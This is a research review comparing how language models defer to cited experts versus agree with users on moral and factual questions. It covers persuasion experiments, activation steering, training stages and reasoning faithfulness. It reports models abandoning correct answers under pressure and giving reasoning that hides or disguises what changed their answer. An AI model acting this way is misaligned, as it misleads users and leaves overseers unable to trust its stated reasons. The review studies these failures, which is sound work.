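|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The user's answer sways all three models more than another AI's does. It also seems to sway them more than the opinion of unnamed others. In a companion test, a prompt saying "Some people think position X is reasonable" persuaded the same three models in 29%, 36% and 47% of trials. The exact gaps between these rates and those for the user's answer mean little, because the wording differs in more than the source. The user's apparently greater influence is a further reason not to treat the friend in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments as equivalent to the user.

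A position attributed to nobody gives a rough control. On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch inserted a position in neutral wording, and GPT-4o switched to it in 10.8% of trials. If the rate is similar on the full set, about three-quarters of the 44% comes from mentioning the user.

In the five newer models, which include GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, these differences are much smaller. GPT-5.4 adopted a position presented as its own earlier answer in 12% of trials and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%, with the other three in between. The models adopted such positions at most 28 points more often than the user's and 5 to 27 points more often than another AI's, so at least one of them gave another AI's answer slightly more weight than the user's. A strong pull toward the user may therefore have been limited to particular generations of models.

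The source also seems to affect only whether a model adopts a position, not whether it keeps it. After each successful trial, Wang and Koch argued for the model's original answer. GPT-4o kept its new position about 24% of the time, and the rates for the three sources were within a percentage point of one another. Nobody has tested this with expert endorsements, but if they work the same way, a model would adopt a professor's view more readily than a neighbor's and be no harder to talk out of it.

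The distance between a proposed position and the model's baseline complicates any comparison of sources. When Wang and Koch gave the models arguments for positions at various points on the scale, the models moved readily toward nearby positions and much less toward distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved toward the proposed position in 157 trials where it was four or more points away. A professor whose view is two points from the baseline will therefore look more persuasive than a user whose view is five points away, even if credentials have no effect. Yes/no questions such as those in ETHICS hide this problem because the only alternative they offer is the opposite answer.

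"The user's previous answer was 6" is still quite different from "I think she should report him". Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) come closer to the second in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*. They wrote morally ambiguous scenarios with the help of AI and asked three sizes of GPT-5.4 to rate them on a scale from negative to positive, with and without a rating stated by the user. The models moved most consistently toward the user when the user's rating was negative. A strongly positive rating had a weak effect or pushed the model the other way. So a recent model can still follow the user on a moral question, but it does so more consistently when the user condemns than when the user approves.

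### Narrators who defend themselves

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar asymmetry in Reddit posts whose authors ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers added one sentence to each post and asked four models who was at fault. Adding the user opinion "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points, although a sycophantic model would be expected to clear the narrator.

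In one case, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure about drinking Earl Grey, since caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. When a sentence claiming that he had done nothing wrong replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". The models may have treated the sentence as a sign of his character.

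Other people's opinions shifted verdicts more when they were unfavorable to the narrator. A sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" added 4.3 points to the narrator's share of sole blame, the largest shift of its kind. "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" did less to clear the narrator than a sentence claiming the other party had behaved this way before. Like the friends in the yes/no experiments, these supporters have no expertise, and the user reports their view.

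Cues of this type flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Roughly 3 points of this is noise, since the same model's verdicts differed across three runs on 8.3% of dilemmas, and usually only one of the three runs departed from the majority verdict used as the baseline. The remaining shift of about 8 points covers six different cues, some of which add facts about past behavior, so an opinion alone probably has a smaller effect.

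Users' self-defense backfires, but this does not mean that models judge their users harshly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models were given the same Reddit conflicts from opposing sides and affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Models appear more likely to side with users who tell the story from their own point of view, but less likely to do so when users insist on their innocence. In the nurse's case the user is a bystander with nothing to defend, so neither effect should be strong.

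Unfavorable opinions seem to have more force than favorable ones, so if the professor condemned the colleague and the user excused him, the professor's opinion would have more influence because it was unfavorable, not because it came from an expert. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, address this problem by comparing the model's answer to each moral choice without any influence, with an influence toward option A and with a matched influence toward option B. The models' baseline preferences accounted for only a limited share of the asymmetries they found. A model that seems neutral between two options may therefore be much easier to push toward one of them, which a test with a single cue in one direction would miss.

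### Setting the two halves side by side

Comparing an expert figure from one study with a user figure from another gives opposite rankings for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o flipped about 10% of its label-matching verdicts after the strongest expert note in Kim and Flanigan's study, and adopted the user's previous answer 44% of the time in Wang and Koch's. Qwen2.5-72B changed its judgment in at least 19 of 20 cases after the panel of ethicists, and in 10% of cases after the sentences that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to the Reddit posts. The questions, scales and definitions of a change differ in both comparisons, and those differences are probably large enough to produce either ranking.

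A somewhat better method is to measure experts and users against another AI, a source that both halves of the comparison share. With groups of nine on ETHICS, experts led other LLMs by 25 points. In the three older models tested by Wang and Koch, the user led another AI by 27, 12 and 39 points, an average of 26. The two leads are about equal, but the comparison is weak because it sets match rates for groups of nine against adoption rates for a single source. In the newer models the user's lead has mostly disappeared. We can't tell whether the experts' lead has shrunk too, because every expert result on moral questions described here comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

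The table shows which cues each team used on moral questions.

| Study | Expert | The user | Other people | Another AI | Moral material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and Tiganj | One to nine "domain experts" | – | One to nine friends | One to nine LLMs | 300 ETHICS items |
| Kim and Flanigan | Notes citing reviewers, authorities or leading experts | – | A share or majority of respondents | – | 2,000 ETHICS items |
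| Huang, Kwak and An | A panel of ethicists plus a named philosopher | – | – | – | 40 judgments |
| Wang and Koch | – | The user's "previous answer" | "Some people" | Another AI's "previous answer" | 78 dilemmas |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | – | The narrator's self-defense or self-doubt | People the narrator talked to | – | 2,939 Reddit posts |
| Zhou and colleagues | – | The user's own rating | – | – | Ambiguous scenarios |

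None of the six teams compared an expert, such as a professor of ethics, with a user's "I think" on the same moral question, and none compared a professional body with any other source.

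## Is deference to a credentialed source the same as agreement with the user?

Deference to a credentialed source is probably not the same as agreement with the user, but the evidence comes from trivia, exam and medical questions. None of the experiments comparing the two asked for a moral verdict, so it is untested whether the results hold for a case like the nurse's. Unlike the moral experiments, several of them attribute the same wrong answer to an expert and to the user on the same questions. The questions also have answer keys, so researchers can tell whether a cue misled a model or corrected it.

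### What a higher rank adds

Mammen and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives a model a hint. They gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, with four ranks of endorser in each field. In medicine the ranks were first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician, and in algebra they ran from high schooler to professor. Each question appeared nine times, once with no endorsement, then with each rank endorsing the right answer and, separately, a wrong one.

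The table shows how endorsements changed the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, on medical exam questions. Its baseline accuracy was 54.3%.

| Who endorses an answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Answers that stayed the same after the wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | 80% |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 | 80% |
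| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 76% |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 39% |

Most of the harm occurs in the last step, from resident to physician. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the options, fell by 0.26 after the physician's endorsement and rose by 0.13 after the first-year student's.

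The model became less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. The paper's text describes this effect as near zero, but its results table gives a drop of 12.7 points. Accuracy also fell by 8 and 9 points in two Gemma models. These models seem to treat a student's endorsement as evidence against the answer. An experiment that compared a professor only with a student, without also asking the question with no endorsement, would therefore overstate the professor's influence.

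The gradient is less reliable on algebra, where a professor's wrong endorsement made three of the 11 models more accurate, one of them by 11 points. Deference can't explain these gains. The models had to name a letter without working through the problem, and their baseline accuracy was between 18% and 36% on questions with up to five options. A model that is close to guessing will change its answer for almost any reason, which weakens Mammen and colleagues' reading of the frequent answer changes on algebra as a sign of greater susceptibility.

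In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three open models hints from the same four medical ranks, all endorsing the same wrong answer. After the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B, against a baseline of about 60%. The true drop may be larger, because they also say they scored only questions each model had answered correctly by itself, which would make the baseline 100%. The number of answers Gemma changed is easier to interpret, and it rose from 68 after the first-year student's hint to 117 after the third-year student's and 291 after the resident's.

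Some of this gradient is reasonable, since a physician is more likely than a first-year student to be right about a medical exam question. But the models gave up correct answers worryingly often.

### When users claim the credential themselves

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, test the effect of a user's own credentials separately from that of someone else's. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, presenting each question alone, with a correct claim, and with an incorrect claim. They worded the claims in 21 ways. In three of these, the user says "I think the answer is X" after claiming to be an expert in the area, an expert in another area, or not an expert. Accuracy differed by at most two points among the three. When the user instead attributed an incorrect answer to an expert in the area, accuracy fell 16 points below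 the baseline of about 57%.

Only one wording lowered accuracy more, by 29 points, and it involves no credential: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues attribute the drop to presenting the opinion as shared by the user and the model. Part of it may also come from the question, which asks what "we" think right after the user has stated it. Every "I think" wording, including "I am very sure", lowered accuracy less than the absent expert did.

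An earlier experiment also found that users' claims of expertise have little effect on how often models agree with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on exam questions from 57 subjects, with a user who always believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced practitioner changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. Changing "I believe" to "They believe" lowered agreement in all seven models.

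These results suggest that citing a professor has two opposing effects. The opinion loses the extra weight that models give to the user's own views, but it gains the weight of a credential, which users can't seem to claim for themselves.

Joswin and colleagues dispute the conclusion that claimed expertise matters little, arguing that Wang and colleagues described levels of skill rather than recognized professional roles, that the user's field often had nothing to do with the question, and that models may discount a credential anyone can claim. The first objection is only partly right, because one of Wang and colleagues' "advanced" users is a professor of computer science. The mismatch of fields can't be the whole explanation either, since the expert users in Seo and colleagues' experiment claim relevant expertise and still gain almost nothing. That leaves the discount for unverifiable claims,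 which is plausible but odd, because "a physician thinks the answer is B" is no easier to check than "I am a physician".

Medicine may be an exception. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that the user's role did affect how often models accepted false medical claims, in both single-turn and multi-turn exchanges. It also found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. In single-turn trials, a question one standard deviation above average had about 67 times the odds of a sycophantic answer, compared with 3.2 times for a model one standard deviation above average. If medical questions differ this much, there is little reason to expect a rate measured on them to hold for moral dilemmas.

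Some experiments do not clearly separate the user from the expert. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares "I think" with "The attending physician believes" and presents both as tests of how much expertise the model attributes to the user, although the physician could easily be someone other than the user.

Kumar and Chopra compared a "verified source" with a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure", using the same 1,024 trivia questions and wrong answers for both. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of wrong answers.

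| Model | Verified source | Self-described expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The two effects were closer in the other three models. The user's effect was 85% as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% as large in OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 almost ignored the self-described expert but followed the source, as one would expect if their developers had trained them to resist users but not to question sources. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed neither.

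"Verified" also implies more than a title does, because it suggests that somebody has already checked the answer. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged note ("One source suggests") and 67% of the time after "According to the verified source". A note that only reports a professor's opinion should have an effect somewhere between those two.

Differences in wording explain much of the gap between the source and the user. In a further experiment, Kumar and Chopra reduced the two cues to matching fields that differed only in whether the speaker was labelled "verified expert source" or "user". The gap in compliance fell from 34.8 to 15.6 points in Qwen3.5, from 86.5 to 38.9 in GPT-OSS and from 58.8 to 26.5 in OLMo-3.1. The matching version also dropped the user's claim to be an expert, and removing that claim should have widened the gap if it carried much weight.

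### Removing one influence from inside the model

A model might follow a source more than a user because one process inside it responds more strongly to sources, or because separate processes handle sources and users. Kumar and Chopra tried to determine which by altering the models' internal state.

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a note in which a verified source endorses a wrong answer, subtracted the average for the same questions without the note, and scaled the difference to length one. The result is a *direction* for the source cue, written v̂. They computed another direction in the same way for the self-described expert.

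They then removed a direction from the activations with this formula:

h′ = h − α (h · v̂) v̂

Here h is the activation, and h · v̂, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far h extends along v̂. Multiplying that number by v̂ gives the part of h that lies along v̂. The formula subtracts this part, entirely when α = 1, and leaves the part of h at right angles to v̂ unchanged. For example, if α = 1, h = (2, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v̂ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

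If compliance with both cues depended on one process, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts. If it depended on separate processes, removing each direction should mainly reduce compliance with the corresponding cue. The table shows the change in wrong answers in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | After the source's wrong answer | After the user's wrong answer |
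|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Qwen3.5 comes closest to the pattern expected if deference to a source and agreement with the user are separate processes. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model slightly more compliant with the user, so the removal did not simply make it answer more accurately. The results for OLMo-3.1 are less clear. Removing the user direction did not affect compliance with the source, but removing the source direction reduced compliance with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. The source direction in that model seems to include something that both cues depend on.

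As a control, Kumar and Chopra removed an "assistant" direction, the difference between a model's activations as an ordinary assistant and its activations while playing other characters. In the three models above, this had almost no effect. In OLMo-2, it reduced compliance with the source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction did (65.9). The source result for OLMo-2 may therefore come from disrupting the model's role as an assistant, and they exclude it from their causal claim.

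Gemma-4 fails in another way. It abandoned 63% of its correct answers after the verified-source note, and its activations moved further along the fitted direction as the wording became more authoritative. But removing that direction only lowered its rate of wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%. A direction can track whether an endorsement is present without determining whether the model follows it, so finding one is not enough to show how a model reaches its answer.

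Kumar and Chopra chose the layers with the largest effects, which tends to inflate the reported effect sizes. The source and user directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.995 in the three main models, where 1 would mean identical directions. In GPT-OSS they are less than six degrees apart, yet removing one had a very different effect from removing the other. Kumar and Chopra interpret this to mean that the directions share a large part that represents an endorsement and differ in a small part that represents who made it. They say that their experiments don't isolate the shared part.

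Kumar and Chopra separately tested the small part of the activation change that differs between the two cues. Let *s* be the average change in activations that the source cue causes and *u* the average change that the user cue causes. Their shared part is m = (s + u)/2. Removing the component of s − u along m leaves a direction that represents only the difference between the cues. Kumar and Chopra pushed activations along this direction without changing the prompt's text. Pushing toward the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two cues, and pushing toward the source raised compliance with the user in all three models. This is fairly strong evidence that the difference affects the answer, although the direction may reflect the word "verified" as much as who is speaking.

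Other results suggest that deference to sources and agreement with users partly overlap. In a separate experiment, Kumar and Chopra added a direction fitted only to source endorsements while a user pressed a false claim over five rounds. Among dialogues where the model first rejected the claim, the share in which it later gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops in at least one example, so part of its increase may be a breakdown rather than agreement. The increases for the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance.

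Mammen and colleagues found a direction for expertise by writing correct answers in the styles of a professor and a high schooler, without labeling either, and taking the average difference in activations. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement, and adding it made low-ranked endorsers more persuasive. A model's representation of expert-sounding prose therefore seems to overlap with its response to a professional title.

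Deference to sources and agreement with users can change separately. Kumar and Chopra took a standard steering method for sycophancy, tuned it for each of the three main models and found that it lowered compliance with a source that was wrong by 3 to 17 points. Compliance with a user who was wrong, which the method was designed to reduce, changed by less than three points. Removing a direction fitted to source endorsements works better in some models. In Qwen3.5, it reduced wrong answers after the source's note from 42.7% to 5.2%. But Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the model could still learn from a source that was right, so a model that ignored every expert would pass their test.

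### Does an endorsement erase the right answer?

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a physician's wrong hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations, and that the damage grows with rank.

Part of Joswin and colleagues' evidence comes from the *logit lens*, which reads off the answer a model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the hint had almost no visible effect until layer 28, when the probability of the correct answer fell sharply and that of the physician's answer rose sharply. The switch came at layer 29 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. They call these late layers, though layer 17 is only about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers.

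The claim of erasure is based on *probes*, small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from activations. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations for the bare questions, then applied them to prompts with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma flipped, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The probes continued to work on questions where Gemma resisted.

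This shows that the hint changed what the probes were reading, but it may not show that the correct answer was gone. Joswin and colleagues use activations at the last token, where the model is preparing to print a letter. On questions the model gets right without the hint, that letter is the correct one, so a probe may have learned to read the upcoming letter rather than the medical knowledge behind it. Such a probe would have to fail on a flipped question, because the model is about to print the physician's letter instead. The below-chance score fits this explanation.

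A better test would be to train new probes with the hint present and apply them to all the tokens of the question. If none could recover the correct answer, the case for erasure would be much stronger. In one of Joswin and colleagues' own examples, a wrong hint evidently left the model's knowledge of the physiology intact, since the model still worked out the correct urine values for a diabetic patient before choosing an option that contradicted them.

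Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the effect of the hint. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician and added it to the activations for the bare question. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers they tested. Adding the average difference over all questions worked no better than adding a random vector. They conclude that the effect is tied to each question and that simple steering can't remove it, which seems to contradict Kumar and Chopra's success with averages.

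The experiments may disagree because their averages capture different effects. Just before a model prints a letter, the hint's effect could be largely a push toward a particular letter. The physician endorses A on some questions and C on others, so averaging would cancel those pushes. Kumar and Chopra used two answer texts instead of four letters and, in Qwen3.5, worked at layer 5, long before the model forms its answer. Removing a direction there could stop the model from processing the endorsement at all.

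Wang and colleagues scored how strongly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B favored each option. When the prompt included the user's wrong belief, the preference for that belief became dominant at about layer 19, close to the layer 17 that Joswin and colleagues found for the physician's hint in the same model. This small difference in depth does little to distinguish deference from agreement.

A third party's rank seems to have a clear effect on activations in those layers, while a user's has almost none, at least in these small models. Wang and colleagues found that activations for beginner, intermediate and advanced users largely overlapped, which fits their finding that claimed expertise barely changed the answers. Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's hint changed Gemma's activations much more than hints from the other ranks did, with an average vector of length 61 compared with 41 to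 45.

### Where the tendencies come from in training

A chat model begins as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. It then undergoes instruction tuning on example responses, usually followed by preference training on judgments about which of two replies is better. If deference to experts and agreement with users arose at different stages, that would be a reason to think of them as separate.

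Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of five model families at successive training stages. They used multiple-choice questions and varied who favored a given option: the user, a professor specializing in the topic, a stranger, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They measured how far each claim moved the model, as well as whether its answer flipped. They define the *gap* as the log of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The *push* is the amount by which a claim shrinks the gap.

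Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 4%. The gap between their log probabilities is ln(20), or about 3. If a professor's claim pushes the model toward the suggested answer by 2, a gap of 1 remains and the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities had been 50% and 25%, the gap would have been only 0.7, and the same push would have flipped the answer. A model can therefore flip less often than another because it began with larger gaps. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage made the models' typical lead over the second choice two to twenty times larger, so their flip rates fell even when the push did not.

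Base models already changed their answers more in response to a claim from a professor than one from an unreliable stranger, and more in response to stronger wording than weaker wording. Yao and colleagues compared each base model with its finished version, using ten pairs of claims on four sets of questions, and both versions ranked the pair in the same order in 196 of 200 cases. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to predict text learns that answers attributed to specialists are often right. If so, the ranking could be different for moral questions, because people often write about ethicists to disagree with them.

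The same ranking includes the user's own claims. In base models, "I think the answer is X" and the professor's statement each pushed the model toward X about one unit more than a sentence that merely mentioned X. In the finished versions of three families, both advantages grew to between two and four units, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by roughly 7 to 55. The user's "I insist the answer is X" had the strongest effect, ahead of the professor's statement. Seo and colleagues found the reverse, with an absent expert doing more harm than a very confident user. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, so it isn't settled which cue is stronger, even for factual questions.

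Models' responses to user objections developed differently during training. When Yao and colleagues replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. When the reply was instead "I think the answer is X", models trained beyond the base stage switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

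Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and learn to give in to pushback during later training. The distinction depends on whether a claim is made at the start or as a later objection, not on whether it comes from an expert or a user. A user who opens with "I think she should report him" is making the kind of claim that base models already weigh, much as they weigh a professor's.

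In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure agreement with users in three families of open models, including Tülu 3, which Yao and colleagues also tested. After training on example responses, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. People may still prefer agreeable replies, as Sharma and colleagues found, but in these models most of the tendency to agree appeared before preference training. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that models learn from example responses to treat a user's opinion like an instruction.

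Yang and colleagues' base models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, while Yao and colleagues describe steady base models, but the two papers tested different objections. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user's rebuttals escalated to claims of expertise, reasons and citations. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model tested in both papers, abandoned its answers 59% of the time under those rebuttals and about half the time when Yao and colleagues' user simply named another answer. It mostly kept its answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?"

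One of the three benchmarks contains moral material, including Reddit posts in which other readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. It scores whether a reply validates the poster's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the poster's framing. Scores rose from 41–53% in base models to 75–84% after training on example responses, the largest increase of any benchmark. The benchmark measures how the model treats the person asking, not whether its verdict changed, and the prompts never cite an expert.

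## Do models name the expert or present the expert's view as their own?

Suppose the professor supports her view of the nurse's case by saying that old medicine could harm the colleague's sister, and the model changes its verdict to match hers. The model could then explain its new verdict in four ways.

| What the model does | Sample explanation | Possible after a bare endorsement? |
|---|---|---|
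| Cites the expert as its reason | "A professor of medical ethics thinks she should report him, and I give that a lot of weight." | Yes |
| Repeats the expert's argument and credits her | "As the professor points out, old medicine could harm his sister, so the nurse should report him." | No |
| Repeats the argument as its own | "Old medicine could harm his sister, so the nurse should report him." | No |
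| Invents other reasons for the expert's conclusion | "If she keeps quiet, the next person to take something will expect the same, so she should report him." | Yes |

A bare endorsement contains no argument to repeat, so the model can only cite the expert or come up with its own reasons. Those reasons may match the expert's, but they are still the model's contribution because they aren't in the prompt. Most expert cues in the experiments so far were bare endorsements, so those experiments can't show how often models repeat an expert's argument.

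Borrowing is hard to prove even when the prompt contains an argument, since the model might have thought of it anyway. One check is to ask the question without the professor's argument and count how often the model's explanations raise the same point. If 40 of 100 mention the risk to the sister, its appearance after the professor's argument proves little. If 5 of 100 mention it without the professor and 60 of 100 with her, most of the 60 are borrowed.

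Real explanations also mix these types. A model can cite the professor and add its own reasons, or it can name her and then claim to have reached the same conclusion independently. Such claims of independence cause most of the disagreement among researchers about how often models acknowledge an expert.

### Moral verdicts that yielded to an expert

In one version of Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers drew 500 of these reasoning traces from cases in which a model abandoned an answer that matched the label and followed a misleading note. Of these, 125 came from cases in which experts had endorsed an answer to a moral question. GPT-4o-mini assigned each trace to one of four categories.

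| Category | What the model writes | Moral, expert note | Moral, majority note | Factual, expert note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind surrender | The note is the only reasoning | 1.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Premise distortion | The model misstates the question | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Reason-answer dissociation | The reasoning supports the labeled answer, but the final answer follows the note | 13.6% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
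| Flawed reasoning | The model discusses the question but uses the note as a premise | 82.4% | 80.8% | 68.8% |

The models relied on the expert note alone in only two of the 125 moral traces that included one, and built it into a flawed argument in 103. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models rationalize rather than deliberate. This would mean that models usually turn an expert's moral view into an argument instead of citing the expert, but there are several reasons to doubt that the figures show this.

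The prompt discouraged citing the expert. It told the model to break down the logical facts, "ignoring any irrelevant social noise", so a model that classed the note as social noise had instructions not to discuss it. It also limited the reasoning to one or two short sentences, which left little room to both mention the expert and make an argument. Blind surrender may therefore be rare only because the models left the note out of their reasoning, even though it still changed their answers.

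The categories don't record whether the model names the expert. Suppose one model writes, "Respected authorities favor Option B, and people should keep their promises, so B," and another writes, "People should keep their promises, so B." Both discuss the question and could count as flawed reasoning, but only the first mentions the experts. The 82.4% could be any mixture of these two kinds of response. The published sample for this category, the trace about staying up late for one's boss, shows that unacknowledged influence occurs, but not how often.

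The labeler was also one of the nine models in the experiment, and Kim and Flanigan finalized its instructions using a trial set of 30 traces. A person could answer the central question in an afternoon by rereading the 103 traces and counting those that mention experts, authorities or the note.

The sample probably over-represents weak models. Kim and Flanigan balanced it by domain and type of note but don't describe balancing it by model. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B followed strong misleading notes on 91% of the moral questions at issue, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. A random draw would therefore contain nearly three traces from Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, for every one from GPT-4o.

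The 17 traces classified as reason-answer dissociation are easier to interpret. In these, the model argued for its baseline verdict but then gave the experts' verdict, so an attentive reader could see that something other than the argument had determined the answer. The expert and majority notes produced almost the same distribution, with 103 and 101 traces of flawed reasoning. If models treated an ethicist's opinion as more respectable to cite than a poll, one might have expected them to defer more openly to the experts.

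### Professors in exam questions

Studies of exam questions have directly measured whether models acknowledge an expert's influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added sentences such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the professor's answer. Another model then judged whether the reasoning attributed the switch to the professor's opinion. They used a professor instead of a user because they found that models at the time were less influenced by a user's opinion.

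Three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, credited the professor in 47% (Qwen), 68% (Gemini) and 59% (DeepSeek-R1) of these cases. The highest rate among ordinary chat models was 13%. To count, a model had to suggest that it would otherwise have answered differently, not just repeat the sentence about the professor.

In one of Kim and Flanigan's examples, the question is which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The Qwen model's reasoning identifies the Mississippian culture as the best fit, then mentions that the professor chose the Hohokam and that it should respect this choice. Its final answer is Hohokam. The model defers openly to an expert, but Kim and Flanigan's scheme has no obvious category for this. The reasoning supports the right answer and the final answer follows the cue, which suggests dissociation, but the model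 also uses the professor's choice as a premise, which suggests flawed reasoning.

Chua and Evans also tested a long argument for one option as a cue. The models credited the argument with changing their answer in 16%, 47% and 34% of cases, 21 to 31 percentage points less often than they credited the professor. This is the closest evidence on whether models present a borrowed argument as their own, and it suggests that they often do. A restated argument is easy to absorb because it looks like any other step in the model's reasoning. If the same holds for the nurse, models may credit a professor less often when she explains her view than when she only states it.

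Some of the answers that changed without crediting the expert changed by chance, since 1% to 5% of answers changed without any cue, compared with about 10% to 30% with one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) provides the largest set of figures. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam and graduate-level science questions, using six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject. Young calls this the sycophancy hint, but this report counts it as an expert endorsement because the professor is not the user. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 53.9% of the professor cases. The only lower rate was 35.5%, for the hint that the model had chosen the answer itself in an earlier conversation.

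Using the same questions and models, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, describes the professor hint as the most openly acknowledged of the six. In 58.8% of the cases where models followed it, they referred to the professor in both their reasoning and their answer, in 38.7% only in their reasoning, and in 2.4% in neither. (This paper also recalls the 53.9% as the lowest rate in *Lie to Me*, which it was not.)

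### Two rankings from the same traces

The two results conflict only if both studies measured the same thing. A third paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares methods of scoring the traces from *Lie to Me*. One method looks for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sends any trace that has none to a panel of three models. The other asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

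| Source of the hinted answer | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |

The professor ranks first by one method and fourth by the other. The panel members received the same strict question as Sonnet, but they barely affected the professor's figure because they saw only the 3% of traces that had no matching phrase.

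Of the 2,034 professor traces, 1,095 passed both tests, 54 failed both, 883 passed only the phrase test, and two passed only Sonnet's. The two tests agreed on 56.5% of the traces, hardly more than the 54% expected if each had passed traces at random at its own overall rate.

The 883 disputed traces mention the professor without clearly relying on the professor's view. In Young's typical example, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. A phrase search detects the mention, while Sonnet judges the analysis to be independent. The equivalent in the nurse's case would be "A professor of medical ethics favors reporting. Having weighed the considerations myself, I agree."

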